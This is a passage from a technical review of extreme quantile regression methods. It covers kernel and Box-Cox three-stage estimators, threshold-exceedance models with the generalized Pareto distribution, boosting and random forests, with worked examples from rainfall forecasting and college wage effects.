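The kernel K gives more weight to cases close to x and none to cases further away than the bandwidth h. Inverting this estimate gives local quantiles Q̂(1 − p₀|x). A local version of Hill's estimator then compares quantiles at several fractions wⱼ of p₀, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/3:

ξ̂(x) = the sum of ln[Q̂(1 − wⱼp₀|x) / Q̂(1 − p₀|x)], divided by the sum of ln(1/wⱼ).

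In a power-law tail, each logarithm in the numerator equals ξ(x) · ln(1/wⱼ), so the ratio is ξ(x). Weissman's formula then extrapolates to the extreme quantile, using separate values of the starting quantile and the index at each x.

The method assumes only that the tail is heavy at every x and changes smoothly with x, but it needs far more data. With 1,000 cases and one predictor spread evenly between 0 and 1, a window of 0.1 on either side of x holds about 200 cases, of which ten lie above the local 0.95-quantile. If ξ = 0.5, an estimate at p = 0.0005 that is one standard error off is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.1, so estimates within one standard error of the true value, 44.7, range from 21 to 94. With two predictors and the same window in each direction, only 40 cases remain, two of them above the local 0.95-quantile.

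Daouia, Gardes and Girard (2013), in *On kernel smoothing for extremal quantile regression*, extended the approach to light and bounded tails by using kernel versions of Pickands's estimator. They tested it on 400 simulated samples of 200 observations, at exceedance probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. Extrapolation clearly beat the plain kernel quantile only with Student's t errors. With normal or bounded errors, the plain kernel quantile was slightly better.

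Even in the Student's t case, the best estimator of ξ had a root mean squared error of 0.53, while the true index lay between 0.1 and 0.5. Daouia and colleagues had also chosen each estimator's bandwidth and starting level to minimise the error against the truth, which is impossible with real data. In a simulation by Velthoen and colleagues, the 2011 estimator did clearly worse than the two other methods in every setting, although it was the only one whose assumptions always held.

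### Rainfall in Chicago and the Netherlands

Rainfall is a natural application because drainage systems have to cope with amounts that may never have occurred in the local record. Wang and colleagues used their methods to predict daily precipitation in the Chicago area from the coarse output of a climate model, a task called statistical downscaling. They report more stable estimates of the chance of heavy rain than conventional quantile regression gave. Using more of the tail should make estimates more stable, but a stable estimate can still be biased. Wang and colleagues also ran simulations, which are better evidence on accuracy because the true quantiles are known. In these, the extrapolated estimates were more accurate than the conventional ones.

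Velthoen and colleagues tested their estimator on actual forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results is a measure of uncertainty. The highest quantile level available from such an ensemble is 51/52, or about 0.98, and in practice the top result tends to understate extreme rain. The study used this top result as the only predictor of observed rainfall.

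The data cover eight Dutch weather stations from mid-April to mid-October, 2011 to 2017, with forecasts made 24 to 240 hours ahead. Each station contributed about 1,287 days per lead time, or roughly 10,300 cases after pooling. The parallel-curve model applied above the 0.95 level, and the number of tail observations was k = 4n^(1/4), which is only 40 for a sample of 10,000.

A logistic regression estimated the probability of a dry day from the number of ensemble results equal to zero, and the quantile model covered only wet days. If the probability of a dry day is 0.6, for instance, the 0.995-quantile for all days is the (0.995 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.9875-quantile for wet days.

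Velthoen and colleagues validated the forecasts by leaving out one year at a time and comparing the pinball loss with that of a constant forecast, the same quantile of all observed rainfall. At the 51/52 level, both the parallel-curve and the linear method beat the raw ensemble, most clearly at short and very long lead times. At the 0.995 level, which the ensemble cannot provide, both methods beat the constant forecast up to 144 hours ahead. On days when the ensemble forecast substantial rain, both still beat it at most stations for short lead times, but the scores varied much more between stations. The smooth curve was no better than the straight line, so the relationship was probably close to linear.

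These results are good evidence for correcting ensemble forecasts statistically, but weaker evidence for extrapolation. With 10,300 cases, about 51 are expected to exceed the 0.995-quantile. That is enough for a direct fit with one predictor, but the comparison did not include one. The study treats the stations as roughly independent because local showers cause most of the extremes. When one weather system brings extreme rain to several stations at once, there are fewer than 51 separate events.

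### Treatment effects at extreme quantiles

Extrapolation can also address a causal question, such as how much a college education raises the very highest wages. For people with predictors x, the extreme quantile treatment effect is

Δ(x) = Q₁(1 − p|x) − Q₀(1 − p|x),

where Q₁ is the quantile if everyone with predictors x received the treatment and Q₀ the quantile if none did. Each person reveals only one of the two outcomes. The usual remedy is to assume that, among people with the same x, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. One then weights each treated person by 1/π(x) and each untreated person by 1/(1 − π(x)), where π(x) is the probability of treatment.

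*Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* fits weighted linear quantile regressions at intermediate levels, extrapolates each group's quantiles with that group's estimated tail index ξ̂, and takes the difference between groups. It offers two estimators of the index. One applies Hill's idea to a sequence of fitted quantiles at the chosen x. The other applies a weighted Hill estimator to all the outcomes in each group, regardless of x. This is valid because, under linear quantiles, a potential outcome has the same tail index overall as it does at any given x.

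The table shows the second estimator's average absolute errors in three simulation designs, relative to those of weighted quantile regression without extrapolation. Values below 1 favour extrapolation.

| n | np = 10 | np = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.66 to 0.83 | 0.85 to 1.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.39 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 1.30 |
| 50,000 | 0.31 to 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.91 |

At n = 1,000 and np = 0.5, extrapolation did worse than the direct fit in two of the three designs, although the direct fit was systematically too low. An effect is the difference between two extrapolated quantiles, and extrapolation magnifies the error in ξ̂ for each. Smaller samples also forced the starting level towards the centre. With k at 200 out of 1,000, it was barely in the tail. The estimator based on fitted quantiles at x did even worse in small samples and did better only with 50,000 observations and one or two predictors.

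The paper then estimates the effect of college on hourly wages at age 30 for 805 Americans who were between 14 and 21 in 1979. A selection procedure kept three of 19 candidate predictors: living in the Northeast, family income and one component of an aptitude test. At k = 50, the estimated tail index was 0.25 with college and 0.15 without.

| Effect on the hourly wage, in dollars | 0.99-quantile | 0.999-quantile |
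|---|---|---|
| Northeast, median income and test score | 23.79 | 53.55 |
| Elsewhere, median income and test score | 16.10 | 40.52 |
| Whole population, by an earlier method | 18.13 | 44.21 |

Moving from the 30th to the 70th percentile of the test score added about 13 dollars to the effect at the 0.99 level, while family income made almost no difference.

Less than one observation in the whole sample is expected to exceed the 0.999 quantile. The method estimates that quantile by multiplying the starting quantile by 2.8 for college wages and 1.9 for other wages, and these factors differ only because the two tail indices differ. The indices have standard errors of at least 0.035 and 0.021, probably larger because of the weighting, so the 0.10 gap between the indices is at most about 2.4 standard errors. Interpreting the wage difference as an effect of college also requires the three remaining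 predictors to capture everything that influences both college attendance and top wages. Ambition and family connections are plausible exceptions, and they may matter most at the very top of the distribution.

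## Quantile regression after a power transformation

Predictors can stretch the tail in the varying-slope method, but every case has the same tail index ξ. A predictor may also change how heavy the tail is. For example, medical costs could have a heavier tail among patients with several illnesses than among those with one. *Estimation of Extreme Conditional Quantiles Through Power Transformation* (Wang and Li, 2013) introduced a method that allows for this and applied it to medical cost data.

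Proposition 2.1 in Wang and Li's article shows that high quantiles are rarely linear in x if the index ξ varies with x. To see why, suppose that a single predictor x runs from 0 to 1 and that the high quantiles are linear in it. The quantile at x = 0.5 is then the average of the quantiles at the two ends. Let the quantiles be p^(−0.25) at x = 0 and p^(−0.5) at x = 1. At p = 0.0001 these are 10 and 100, which average 55. At p = 10⁻⁸ they are 100 and 10,000, which average 5,050. The heavier tail supplies nearly all of the average, so the index is 0.5 at every x above 0. Only the end point x = 0 can have a lighter tail.

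Taking logarithms can remove the conflict. If Q(1 − p|x) = c(x) · p^(−ξ(x)), then

ln Q(1 − p|x) = ln c(x) + ξ(x) · ln(1/p).

When ln c(x) and ξ(x) are both linear in x, the log quantile is linear in x at every p, even though the tail index varies with x. We can then fit linear quantile regressions to ln Y and exponentiate the fitted quantiles. But the logarithm does not suit every outcome, so Wang and Li choose the transformation from a family that includes it.

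### The Box-Cox family

George Box and David Cox proposed the family in 1964. For a positive outcome y,

Λ(y) = (y^λ − 1)/λ if λ ≠ 0, and ln y if λ = 0.

At λ = 1 this is the original scale minus 1, and at λ = 0.5 it is a square-root scale. The function increases in y for every λ, so quantiles pass through it unchanged. The model is

the τ-quantile of Λ(Y) given x = z′θ(τ) for every τ from τ_L up to 1,

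where z contains the predictors and a constant, and τ_L is a moderately high level such as 0.9. On the original scale, this becomes

Q(τ|x) = (1 + λz′θ(τ))^(1/λ), or exp(z′θ(τ)) when λ = 0.

James Powell introduced Box-Cox quantile regression in 1991, well before anyone combined it with extreme value theory. The transformation parameter λ is hard to estimate. Minimising the pinball loss on the transformed scale fails because λ also changes the units of the loss. If all outcomes exceed 1, a very negative λ squeezes every transformed value towards zero, so the loss shrinks however badly the model fits.

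Gary Chamberlain and Moshe Buchinsky avoided this in the mid-1990s by comparing losses on the original scale. Their procedure fits a regression for each candidate λ, converts the fitted values back and keeps the λ with the smallest pinball loss. Mu and He (2007), in *Power transformation toward a linear regression quantile*, developed an alternative that measures lack of fit by a cumulative sum of residual signs. This helps when the tail is heavy, because an outcome far above the fitted quantile counts no more than one just above it.

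### The three stages

Wang and Li adopt Mu and He's criterion for their first stage. For each candidate λ, they fit the transformed outcomes at level τ_L and compute for each case i

Rᵢ(λ) = (1/n) · the sum of [τ_L − 1{Λ(yⱼ) ≤ fitted value for case j}] over the cases with xⱼ ≤ xᵢ.

With several predictors, xⱼ ≤ xᵢ means that no predictor is larger for case j than for case i. The estimate λ̂ minimises the sum of the squared Rᵢ(λ).

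The criterion detects curvature through a running sum over cases sorted by one predictor. With τ_L = 0.9, an outcome above its fitted quantile adds 0.9 to the sum, and any other outcome subtracts 0.1. Suppose there are 1,000 cases. If 20 of the first 200 outcomes lie above the fit, as expected, the sum at that point is zero. If 30 do, the sum is 27 − 17 = 10, and R is 10/1,000 = 0.01. A fit that is too low at one end of the predictor's range and too high elsewhere will move the sum away from zero in this way, even if exactly 10 per cent of the whole sample lies above the fit.

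The second stage fits linear quantile regressions to Λ(Y) at a sequence of intermediate levels, τⱼ = j/(n + 1), and converts each fitted value back:

Q̂(τⱼ|x) = (1 + λ̂z′θ̂(τⱼ))^(1/λ̂), or the exponential when λ̂ = 0.

The sequence runs from j = n − k to j = n − r, where r is the integer part of n^0.1. With n = 1,000 and k = 50, r is 1, and the levels run from about 0.949 to 0.998. The method treats the converted values at any chosen x as the largest observations in a sample drawn at that x, although few or no cases may have exactly those predictor values.

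The third stage applies Hill's estimator to these values,

ξ̂(x) = (1/(k − r)) · the sum of ln[Q̂(τₙ₋ⱼ|x) / Q̂(τₙ₋ₖ|x)] for j = r, …, k,

and extrapolates with Weissman's formula:

Q̂(1 − p|x) = Q̂(τₙ₋ₖ|x) · ((1 − τₙ₋ₖ)/p)^ξ̂(x).

As in the kernel method, both the starting quantile and the index now depend on x.

### One tail index or many

Estimating a separate index for each x adds noise, especially where the data are sparse. In the simplest case, where predictors only shift the transformed outcome, the variance of ξ̂(x) is approximately (ξ²/k) · z′M⁻¹z, with M the average of zz′. For two independent predictors spread evenly between −1 and 1, z′M⁻¹z is 1 + 3x₁² + 3x₂², which equals 1 in the centre and 7 in a corner. With ξ = 0.5 and k = 50, the standard error of the index is 0.07 in the centre and 0.19 in the corner. After a hundredfold extrapolation, one standard error changes the quantile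 by a factor of 1.4 in the centre and 2.4 in the corner.

If the index is constant or nearly constant, pooling avoids most of this. The pooled estimate ξ̂_p, the average of ξ̂(xᵢ) over all n cases, replaces ξ̂(x) in the extrapolation. Wang and Li report in their review that pooling often gave more stable and more accurate extreme quantiles when ξ varied little. The starting quantile still depends on x, so its noise remains.

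To help with this choice, Wang and Li propose a test based on the spread of the estimated indices:

T = the average of (ξ̂(xᵢ) − ξ̂_p)² over the n cases.

If the true index is constant, kT/ξ² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in two special cases: when predictors only shift the outcome, and when the transformed outcome has a tail index of zero. The number of degrees of freedom equals the number of predictors, leaving out the constant. (Their review prints one fewer, which would leave none in a model with a single predictor.)

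With two predictors, the 5 per cent critical value is 5.99. If k = 50 and the pooled index is 0.5, the test rejects a constant index only when T exceeds 0.030, that is, when the standard deviation of the estimated indices exceeds 0.17. Noise alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.10. The test would therefore not reject if the estimates were split evenly between 0.35 and 0.65, even though a hundredfold extrapolation multiplies the starting quantile by 5 at an index of 0.35 and by 20 at 0.65. Failure to reject is weak evidence that the index is constant, but it can still be a good reason to pool, because the data are then too few to estimate the differences well.

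### What λ implies about the tail

The choice of λ also restricts the tail. Start with λ = 0 and suppose that

ln Y = a(x) + s(x) · E,

where E has an exponential tail, Pr(E > e) ≈ Ce^(−e) with C a constant. Then Y exceeds y when E exceeds (ln y − a(x))/s(x), so

Pr(Y > y|x) ≈ C · (y/e^(a(x)))^(−1/s(x)).

This is a power law with ξ(x) = s(x). The scale of the errors in ln Y becomes the tail index of Y, so a predictor that increases the spread of ln Y makes the tail of Y heavier. This result requires the errors to have an exponential tail. Normal errors give a lognormal outcome, with ξ = 0. If the errors follow a power law, the tail of Y is heavier than any power law, and Weissman's formula does not apply.

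Now let λ be positive and let the transformed outcome have a power-law tail with index ξ*. For large y, Λ(y) is close to y^λ/λ, so y is close to (λΛ)^(1/λ). The quantiles of Λ(Y) grow like p^(−ξ*), and those of Y grow like p^(−ξ*/λ). The tail index is therefore

ξ = ξ*/λ.

The help page for *ThreeStage*, a function in the method's software, gives an example in which the square root of Y is linear in two predictors, with Pareto errors of index 0.5. Y therefore has ξ = 0.5/0.5 = 1 and no finite mean.

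The averaging argument from the original scale also applies on the transformed scale. If the quantiles of Λ(Y) are linear in x and ξ* is positive, then ξ* must be the same at all x except possibly at the edge, and so must ξ*/λ. A negative λ leads to the same conclusion. Taken literally, the model allows a heavy-tailed index to vary throughout the range of x only when λ = 0. A forecaster who trusts the model and is confident that λ is far from zero therefore has a reason to pool estimates of the index across x.

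Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, derive a general formula. If h(y) is the exceedance probability divided by the density, a Box-Cox transformation changes the index from ξ to

ξ + (λ − 1) · (the limit of h(y)/y far into the tail).

For a power law, h(y)/y tends to ξ, so the index becomes λξ. When the index is zero or negative, h(y)/y tends to zero and the index does not change. At the levels that data can reach, however, h(y)/y is still positive, so the transformation changes the apparent index in every case. For example, an exponential outcome with mean 1 has h(y) = 1 and a 0.999-quantile of 6.9. Squaring the outcome leaves the true index at zero but raises the apparent index near that quantile to about 0.14.

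Wadsworth and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in North Sea wave data. An engineer might analyse wave height or its square, which is proportional to the drag on a fixed platform. From weekly maxima of height, they estimated an index of −0.12, which implies a finite upper limit, and a 100-year wave of 14.7 metres. From the squares of the same heights, they estimated an index of 0.11, which implies no upper limit, and, after taking the square root, a 100-year wave of 16.3 metres. They therefore treat λ as an unknown parameter and average the predictions over its plausible values, whereas Wang and Li's procedure uses a single estimate, λ̂.

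The two approaches also use λ for different purposes. Wang and Li look for a scale on which quantiles are linear in the predictors. Wadsworth and colleagues look for a scale on which extreme value approximations work better, as do Teugels and Vanroelen (2004) in *Box–Cox transformations and heavy-tailed distributions*. For Student's t distribution, the approximation improves fastest at λ = 2, but a regression with t-distributed errors need not be linear on that scale.

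### How much a small error in λ matters

Suppose that the transformed quantile at some x is 0.5 · ln(1/p). The table converts it back with four values of λ.

| λ | Quantile at p = 0.05 | Quantile at p = 0.0005 | Ratio | Far into the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.07 | 119 | 23.5 | infinite at p = 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | 4.47 | 44.7 | 10 | power law, ξ = 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.04 | 25.1 | 6.2 | ξ = 0 |
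| 0.2 | 3.71 | 16.9 | 4.6 | ξ = 0 |

The software searches over λ in steps of 0.1 by default, so adjacent rows differ by one step. The formal index changes from 0.5 to 0 between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, but the quantiles at practical levels change much less abruptly. At λ = 0.1, the curve still grows like a power law with index 0.43 near p = 0.05 and 0.36 near p = 0.0005.

The table somewhat overstates the danger of using the wrong λ, because the fitted coefficients would also change. If the λ = 0 row is true and a curve with λ = 0.1 matches it at p = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the ratio is 7.7 instead of 6.2, which is still too low.

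Wang and Li's third stage reduces the error further because it uses the Box-Cox formula only for fitted quantiles within the range of the data, then extrapolates into the tail along a power law. Hill's estimator applied to the matched curve gives an index of about 0.47, and the ratio rises to 8.7. Fitting each intermediate level separately also helps, because the quantiles need not follow any particular curve in p. Without predictors, a wrong λ would do no harm, because each converted value would be the ordinary sample quantile whatever the λ.

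With predictors, a wrong λ distorts how the quantiles change with x. Suppose that the true quantile is p^(−ξ(x)), with ξ(x) rising linearly from 0.25 at x = 0 to 0.75 at x = 1, and that the fits at both ends are exact. At x = 0.5 and p = 0.0005, the true quantile is 44.7. Interpolating between the ends with a slightly wrong λ of 0.1 and then extrapolating gives about 52, which is 15 per cent too high. Using no transformation (λ = 1, the ordinary linear model) gives 136, about three times the true value.

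The power law can also introduce error. If λ = 0.1 is correct and the transformed tail is exponential, the true ratio is 6.2 and the third stage gives 6.8. At a ten-thousandfold extrapolation, the true ratio is 29 and the third stage gives 47.

The method uses the same λ at every level above τ_L. Hong (2013) points out that λ can differ between levels in power-transformed quantile regression, and *Transformed Dynamic Quantile Regression on Censored Data* (Chu, Sit and Xu) uses a separate λ at each level for survival times. The far tail has too few exceedances to estimate a separate λ, but a forecaster can at least repeat the first stage at 0.9 and 0.95 to see whether λ̂ changes.

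### Positive outcomes and failed conversions

The Box-Cox family requires positive outcomes. For data with zeros or negative values, Wang's manual, *Extreme Regression of Quantiles*, describes a constant that the user can add to every outcome before the transformation. The software subtracts it again after converting the quantiles back. The constant still affects the result, because it changes which λ makes the quantiles most nearly linear.

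Converting back can fail even when all the data are positive. The fitted value must satisfy

1 + λz′θ̂ > 0,

and linear quantile regression does not guarantee this. With λ = 0.5, a fitted value of −2.5 makes the left side −0.25, which corresponds to no outcome. When λ is positive, such failures occur at low fitted values and rarely matter for an upper tail. When λ is negative, they occur at high ones. With λ = −0.5, a fitted value of 1.9 converts to 400, a value of 1.99 converts to 40,000, and a value of 2 or more has no counterpart. Just below the limit, a tiny error on the transformed scale becomes a huge one on the original scale.

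Fitzenberger, Wilke and Zhang (2004), in *A Note on Implementing Box-Cox Quantile Regression*, found that this problem also affects the Chamberlain and Buchinsky method of choosing λ, because it must convert the fitted values back for every candidate λ. They simulated 1,000 samples with a true λ of 1.5 and searched between −0.5 and 2.5. On average, 6 to 7 per cent of the observations failed the condition at some point in the search, though none failed it at the true parameter values.

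Fitzenberger and colleagues compare all candidate values of λ on the same cases, keeping only those that are valid over the whole search range, because dropping the failures separately for each λ would mean comparing losses on different sets of cases. They prove that checking the two ends of the range is enough with one predictor and an intercept. They also give a counterexample with two predictors, although the shortcut never failed in their simulations. The modified estimator recovered λ accurately, with an average of 1.500 and a standard deviation of 0.01 in samples of 100.

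Mu and He's criterion avoids the problem in the first stage because it compares outcomes and fitted values on the transformed scale, but Wang and Li's second stage still needs the conversion.

### The EXRQ package

Huixia Judy Wang's R package EXRQ carries out all three stages. RDocumentation's *Extreme Regression of Quantiles* (2016) lists version 1.0, last published in July 2016. The user supplies the target level, the predictor values of interest, the level for estimating λ, and either a fixed k or a set of candidate values.

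To choose k, the package uses the relation ξ* = λξ. For each candidate k, it estimates ξ(x) on the original scale by Hill's method and ξ*(x) on the transformed scale by an estimator that allows any sign. It then picks the k with the smallest average squared difference between λ̂ξ̂(x) and ξ̂*(x). This checks internal consistency, but two estimates with the same bias can still agree.

The source code in *R/EXRQ.R* contains several rules that a user should know about:

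- The search for λ drops cases whose transformed outcome is undefined, so with negative outcomes it may compare different candidates on different cases.
- If a converted quantile is undefined or very close to the limit, the package leaves that level out of the Hill average. For a negative λ, this removes the highest fitted quantiles and tends to lower ξ̂(x). If too many levels fail at some x, the package returns no estimate there.
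- It sorts crossed quantiles into order, but returns a missing index at x if no more than 30 per cent of the steps between neighbouring levels go upwards.
- The pooled index is the average over the predictor values that the user asks about. For a single x, it is identical to the varying index. To get the pooled estimate that Wang and Li define, one has to request estimates at all the observed predictor values.

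For the constancy test, the package reports one p-value from the chi-squared approximation and another that allows the tail's scale to vary with the predictors. The second depends on estimated scale coefficients, which are described in a code comment as "very unstable". Estimates are most likely to be missing where the data are sparse, so leaving out those cases can make the method look more stable than it is.

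### Five estimators compared

In their review, Wang and Li compare the three-stage method with four alternatives. They simulated 500 samples of 2,000 observations from each of four models, with every predictor spread evenly between −1 and 1:

- Model 1 has two predictors, linear quantiles and a constant ξ of 0.5.
- Model 2 has one predictor and an exact Pareto outcome, with ξ = e^(x − 1) rising from 0.14 to 1.
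- Model 3 has two predictors and is linear after a log transformation, with ξ = 0.5 + 0.25x₁.
- Model 4 has one predictor and a Fréchet outcome, with an index that rises and falls twice across the range of x.

The alternatives were a generalized Pareto regression for exceedances over a threshold, Wang and Tsai's 2009 tail index regression, the kernel method and the varying-slope method. The Pareto and tail index regressions both assume that ln ξ(x) is linear in x. The table shows the root integrated mean squared error at the 0.995 level, with the lowest error for each model in bold.

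| Model | Pareto regression | Tail index regression | Kernel | Varying slopes | Three-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.33 | 3.63 | 61.29 | **2.30** | 3.26 |
| 2 | **23.45** | 25.02 | 52.04 | 35.15 | 24.96 |
| 3 | 265 | 221 | 1,918 | 314 | **181** |
| 4 | 7.04 | **4.10** | 4.22 | 4.12 | 4.27 |

The power transformation helped most in Model 3, which it fits exactly. There the three-stage error was 42 per cent below that of the varying-slope method. In Model 1 no transformation was necessary, and the three-stage error was 42 per cent above that of the varying-slope method, which does not use data to estimate λ or a separate index at each x.

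Neither Model 2 nor Model 4 satisfies the assumptions of the three-stage method. In Model 2, the three-stage method had the lowest error at the 0.99 level, 9.58 against 12.09 for the Pareto regression, but was slightly less accurate than the best method at 0.995. Its results also varied widely, with a reported standard error of 29.69 for an error of 24.96. In Model 4, the kernel method was clearly best at 0.99, with an error of 1.90 against 2.79 for the three-stage method, because it could follow the two humps in the index. At 0.995, four of the methods were nearly equal. The kernel method did very badly in Models 1 and 3, where two predictors left too few observations near each x.

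The three-stage estimates were also too low on average in both models that satisfy the method's assumptions. In Model 3 the average bias at the 0.995-quantile was −41, compared with +16 for the Pareto regression. The true 0.995-quantile in Model 3 is about 104 when both predictors are 0 and about 2,900 when both are 1, so these averages depend heavily on the region where the quantile is largest, and the ranking mostly reflects accuracy there.

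With 2,000 observations, ten are expected to exceed the 0.995-quantile. The simulation therefore compares how methods use a small number of tail observations, not how well they extrapolate far beyond the data. It also omits direct quantile regression, so it does not show how much, if at all, extrapolation improves on that method at these levels.

### More flexible models for a varying index

Xu, Wang and Li (2022), in *Extreme Quantile Estimation Based on the Tail Single-Index Model*, propose a model that needs no power transformation. They count Wang and Li's 2013 method among those that are too inflexible for some applications. Their model assumes that the predictors affect the upper tail only through one weighted sum. They estimate the weights by linear quantile regression, then use local regression to let the quantiles and ξ be any smooth function of that sum. The estimates of ξ converge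 more slowly than under the 2013 method, because each uses only cases with similar weighted sums.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on daily deaths in Los Angeles, using six weather and pollution variables as predictors. They repeatedly fitted it to about 800 randomly chosen days and predicted the other 3,190. At the 0.999 level, it had the smallest error of the five methods compared, which did not include the three-stage method. Even so, the number of days on which deaths exceeded the predicted quantile was off by an average of 8.67 binomial standard deviations, or about 15 days. A correct 0.999-quantile would have been exceeded on about three days, so deaths exceeded the prediction several times as often as they should have.

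## Modelling exceedances over a threshold with covariates

Most of the extrapolation methods described so far assume a power law, so they apply only to heavy tails. Daily temperatures and many other outcomes have light or bounded tails. The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) covers heavy, light and bounded tails, because its shape parameter ξ can be positive, zero or negative. In a regression, the GPD's parameters can depend on the predictors.

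Engelke and colleagues describe the general procedure, which has four steps:

1. Choose a moderately high level, such as 0.8 or 0.95, with exceedance probability p₀. Estimate the quantile Q̂(1 − p₀|x) at that level by any method of quantile regression. This is the threshold, and it varies with x.
2. For each case above its own threshold, compute the exceedance zᵢ = yᵢ − Q̂(1 − p₀|xᵢ). Discard the other cases.
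3. Fit a GPD to the exceedances, with a scale σ(x) and a shape ξ(x) that depend on the predictors.
4. Invert the fitted distribution to get the extreme quantile:

Q̂(1 − p|x) = Q̂(1 − p₀|x) + (σ̂(x)/ξ̂(x)) · [(p₀/p)^ξ̂(x) − 1].

The third step usually relies on maximum likelihood. The negative log-likelihood of one exceedance, also called its deviance, is

ℓ(z) = ln σ(x) + (1 + 1/ξ(x)) · ln(1 + ξ(x)z/σ(x)),

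or ln σ(x) + z/σ(x) when ξ(x) = 0. A few large exceedances largely determine the shape. With σ = 4, an exceedance of 4 has a deviance of 2.39 if ξ = 0 and 2.60 if ξ = 0.5, so it slightly favours the lighter tail. An exceedance of 40 has a deviance of 11.4 if ξ = 0 and 6.8 if ξ = 0.5. This one observation outweighs about 21 of the smaller ones.

The table shows the fourth step for two cases with different predictors and p₀ = 0.2.

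| Exceedance probability p | Case A: threshold 10, σ = 4, ξ = 0.25 | Case B: threshold 12, σ = 5, ξ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 27.8 | 24.9 |
| 0.0005 | 65.6 | 34.5 |
| Upper limit | none | 62 |

Case B has a higher threshold and a larger scale than case A. Its quantile is higher at p = 0.05 but only about half as large at p = 0.0005.

Errors in the estimated threshold carry through to the extreme quantiles. If 25 per cent of new outcomes lie above the threshold instead of 20 per cent, and the GPD is correct, outcomes will exceed every higher quantile 1.25 times as often as intended. Flexible models are prone to this error, as Bai and colleagues' experiments with neural networks showed, so counting exceedances on cases left out of the fit is a useful check. When a forest supplies the threshold for a training case, it should use only the trees grown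 without that case.

The choice of p₀ also matters, because several of the studies below use the 0.8 level, which is low for some distributions. The 0.8-, 0.9- and 0.95-quantiles of Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom are 0.94, 1.53 and 2.13. The gaps between them are almost equal, so Pickands's formula gives an index of 0.02, although the true index is 0.25. Larger exceedances raise the likelihood estimate, but it still tends to be too low.

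### How this differs from Weissman's formula

Weissman's formula fixes the GPD scale at ξ times the threshold. For case A, the scale would be 2.5 instead of 4, and the 0.9995-quantile would be 44.7 instead of 65.6. The formula cannot be used for case B, because a negative ξ would make the quantile fall as the event becomes rarer.

Adding a constant to every outcome also affects the two estimates differently. Adding 100 raises the GPD estimate by exactly 100 but, with the same ξ, would raise Weissman's estimate for case A by 447.

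This flexibility makes the estimate of ξ noisier. With k exceedances, the standard error of the GPD estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for Hill's estimator. At ξ = 0.25 it is five times as large, so the GPD needs 25 times as many exceedances for the same precision. The GPD can often fit from a lower threshold than a pure power law can, which provides more exceedances and partly offsets the larger error.

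### Linear and additive models

The simplest regression models ln σ(x) as a weighted sum of the predictors, which keeps the scale positive, and either does the same for ξ(x) or holds it constant. Fitting minimises the total deviance over the weights. With a constant ξ, all exceedances contribute to the same shape estimate, and a small sample can often support only this version.

Additive models replace each weighted predictor with a smooth curve. Valérie Chavez-Demoulin and Anthony Davison introduced them for exceedances in 2005, and Benjamin Youngman later wrote the R package evgam, which fits them by penalized likelihood. The penalty grows with the curvature of each curve, so a curve bends only if this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. evgam estimates the strength of each penalty from the data, which removes much of the manual tuning.

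An additive model captures an interaction between two predictors only if the forecaster includes a term for it, and 40 predictors form 780 possible pairs. Tree-based methods search for interactions automatically and can ignore irrelevant predictors, which is the main reason for using them here. Sébastien Farkas and co-authors used a single tree whose splits maximise the GPD likelihood. A single tree is easy to interpret, but it gives every case in a leaf the same parameters, so the estimates jump at the boundaries between leaves.

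### Gradient boosting

Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, combine many small trees instead. The algorithm starts from a single GPD fitted to all the exceedances, with no predictors, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the exceedances.
2. For each one, compute how its deviance changes with σ and with ξ at the current fit.
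3. Fit one regression tree to the derivatives for σ and another to those for ξ.
4. In each leaf, replace the tree's value with the step that most reduces the deviance there.
5. Add a shrunken version of both trees to the current fit.

The derivative for σ has a simple form:

∂ℓ/∂σ = (σ − z)/(σ(σ + ξz)).

Exceedances larger than σ raise the fitted scale, and smaller ones lower it. When ξ is negative, σ + ξz approaches zero as z nears the upper limit of the fitted distribution, so the derivative for σ becomes extremely large. Velthoen and colleagues therefore cap the gradients. The derivative for ξ also varies greatly between exceedances, so the shape needs further protection. With σ = 4 and ξ = 0.25, its absolute value is about 13 times as large for an exceedance of 40 as for one of 4. The two sequences of trees have separate limits on depth and leaf size, so the forecaster can keep the trees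 for ξ simpler than those for σ, or allow them no splits, which makes ξ constant.

The forecaster chooses the number of trees and their depth by cross-validation, fitting the model without part of the data and measuring its deviance on that part. Deviance is used instead of the seemingly more natural pinball loss at the target level because too few cases exceed that level. With 2,000 cases and p₀ = 0.2, about 400 exceedances contribute to the deviance, while only about one case is expected to lie above the 0.9995-quantile. However, most of those 400 lie close to the threshold, so two models can have nearly the same deviance but give very different estimates of the far tail. In simulations by Velthoen and colleagues, choosing by deviance nevertheless worked well for extreme quantiles.

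In the paper's two simulation studies, boosting was more accurate than both additive GPD models and quantile forests without extrapolation. The advantage was greatest with many predictors and complicated effects. The paper does not prove that the estimates converge to the true values. Existing proofs for boosting assume a convex loss, but the GPD deviance is not convex, and the GPD itself is only an approximation above any finite threshold.

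They also applied the method to daily rainfall in the Netherlands, using weather model output as predictors. The estimated ξ varied with the season. The earlier parallel-curve model for Dutch rainfall could not capture this variation because it used a single ξ for all cases.

### Extremal random forests

A forest can localise the fit instead of building up σ(x) and ξ(x) tree by tree. Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke (2022), in *Extremal Random Forests*, use the forest only to decide which training cases resemble x. Each training case gets a weight wᵢ(x), as in a quantile regression forest. The estimates of σ(x) and ξ(x) then minimise

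the sum of wᵢ(x) · ℓ(zᵢ) over the cases above their thresholds.

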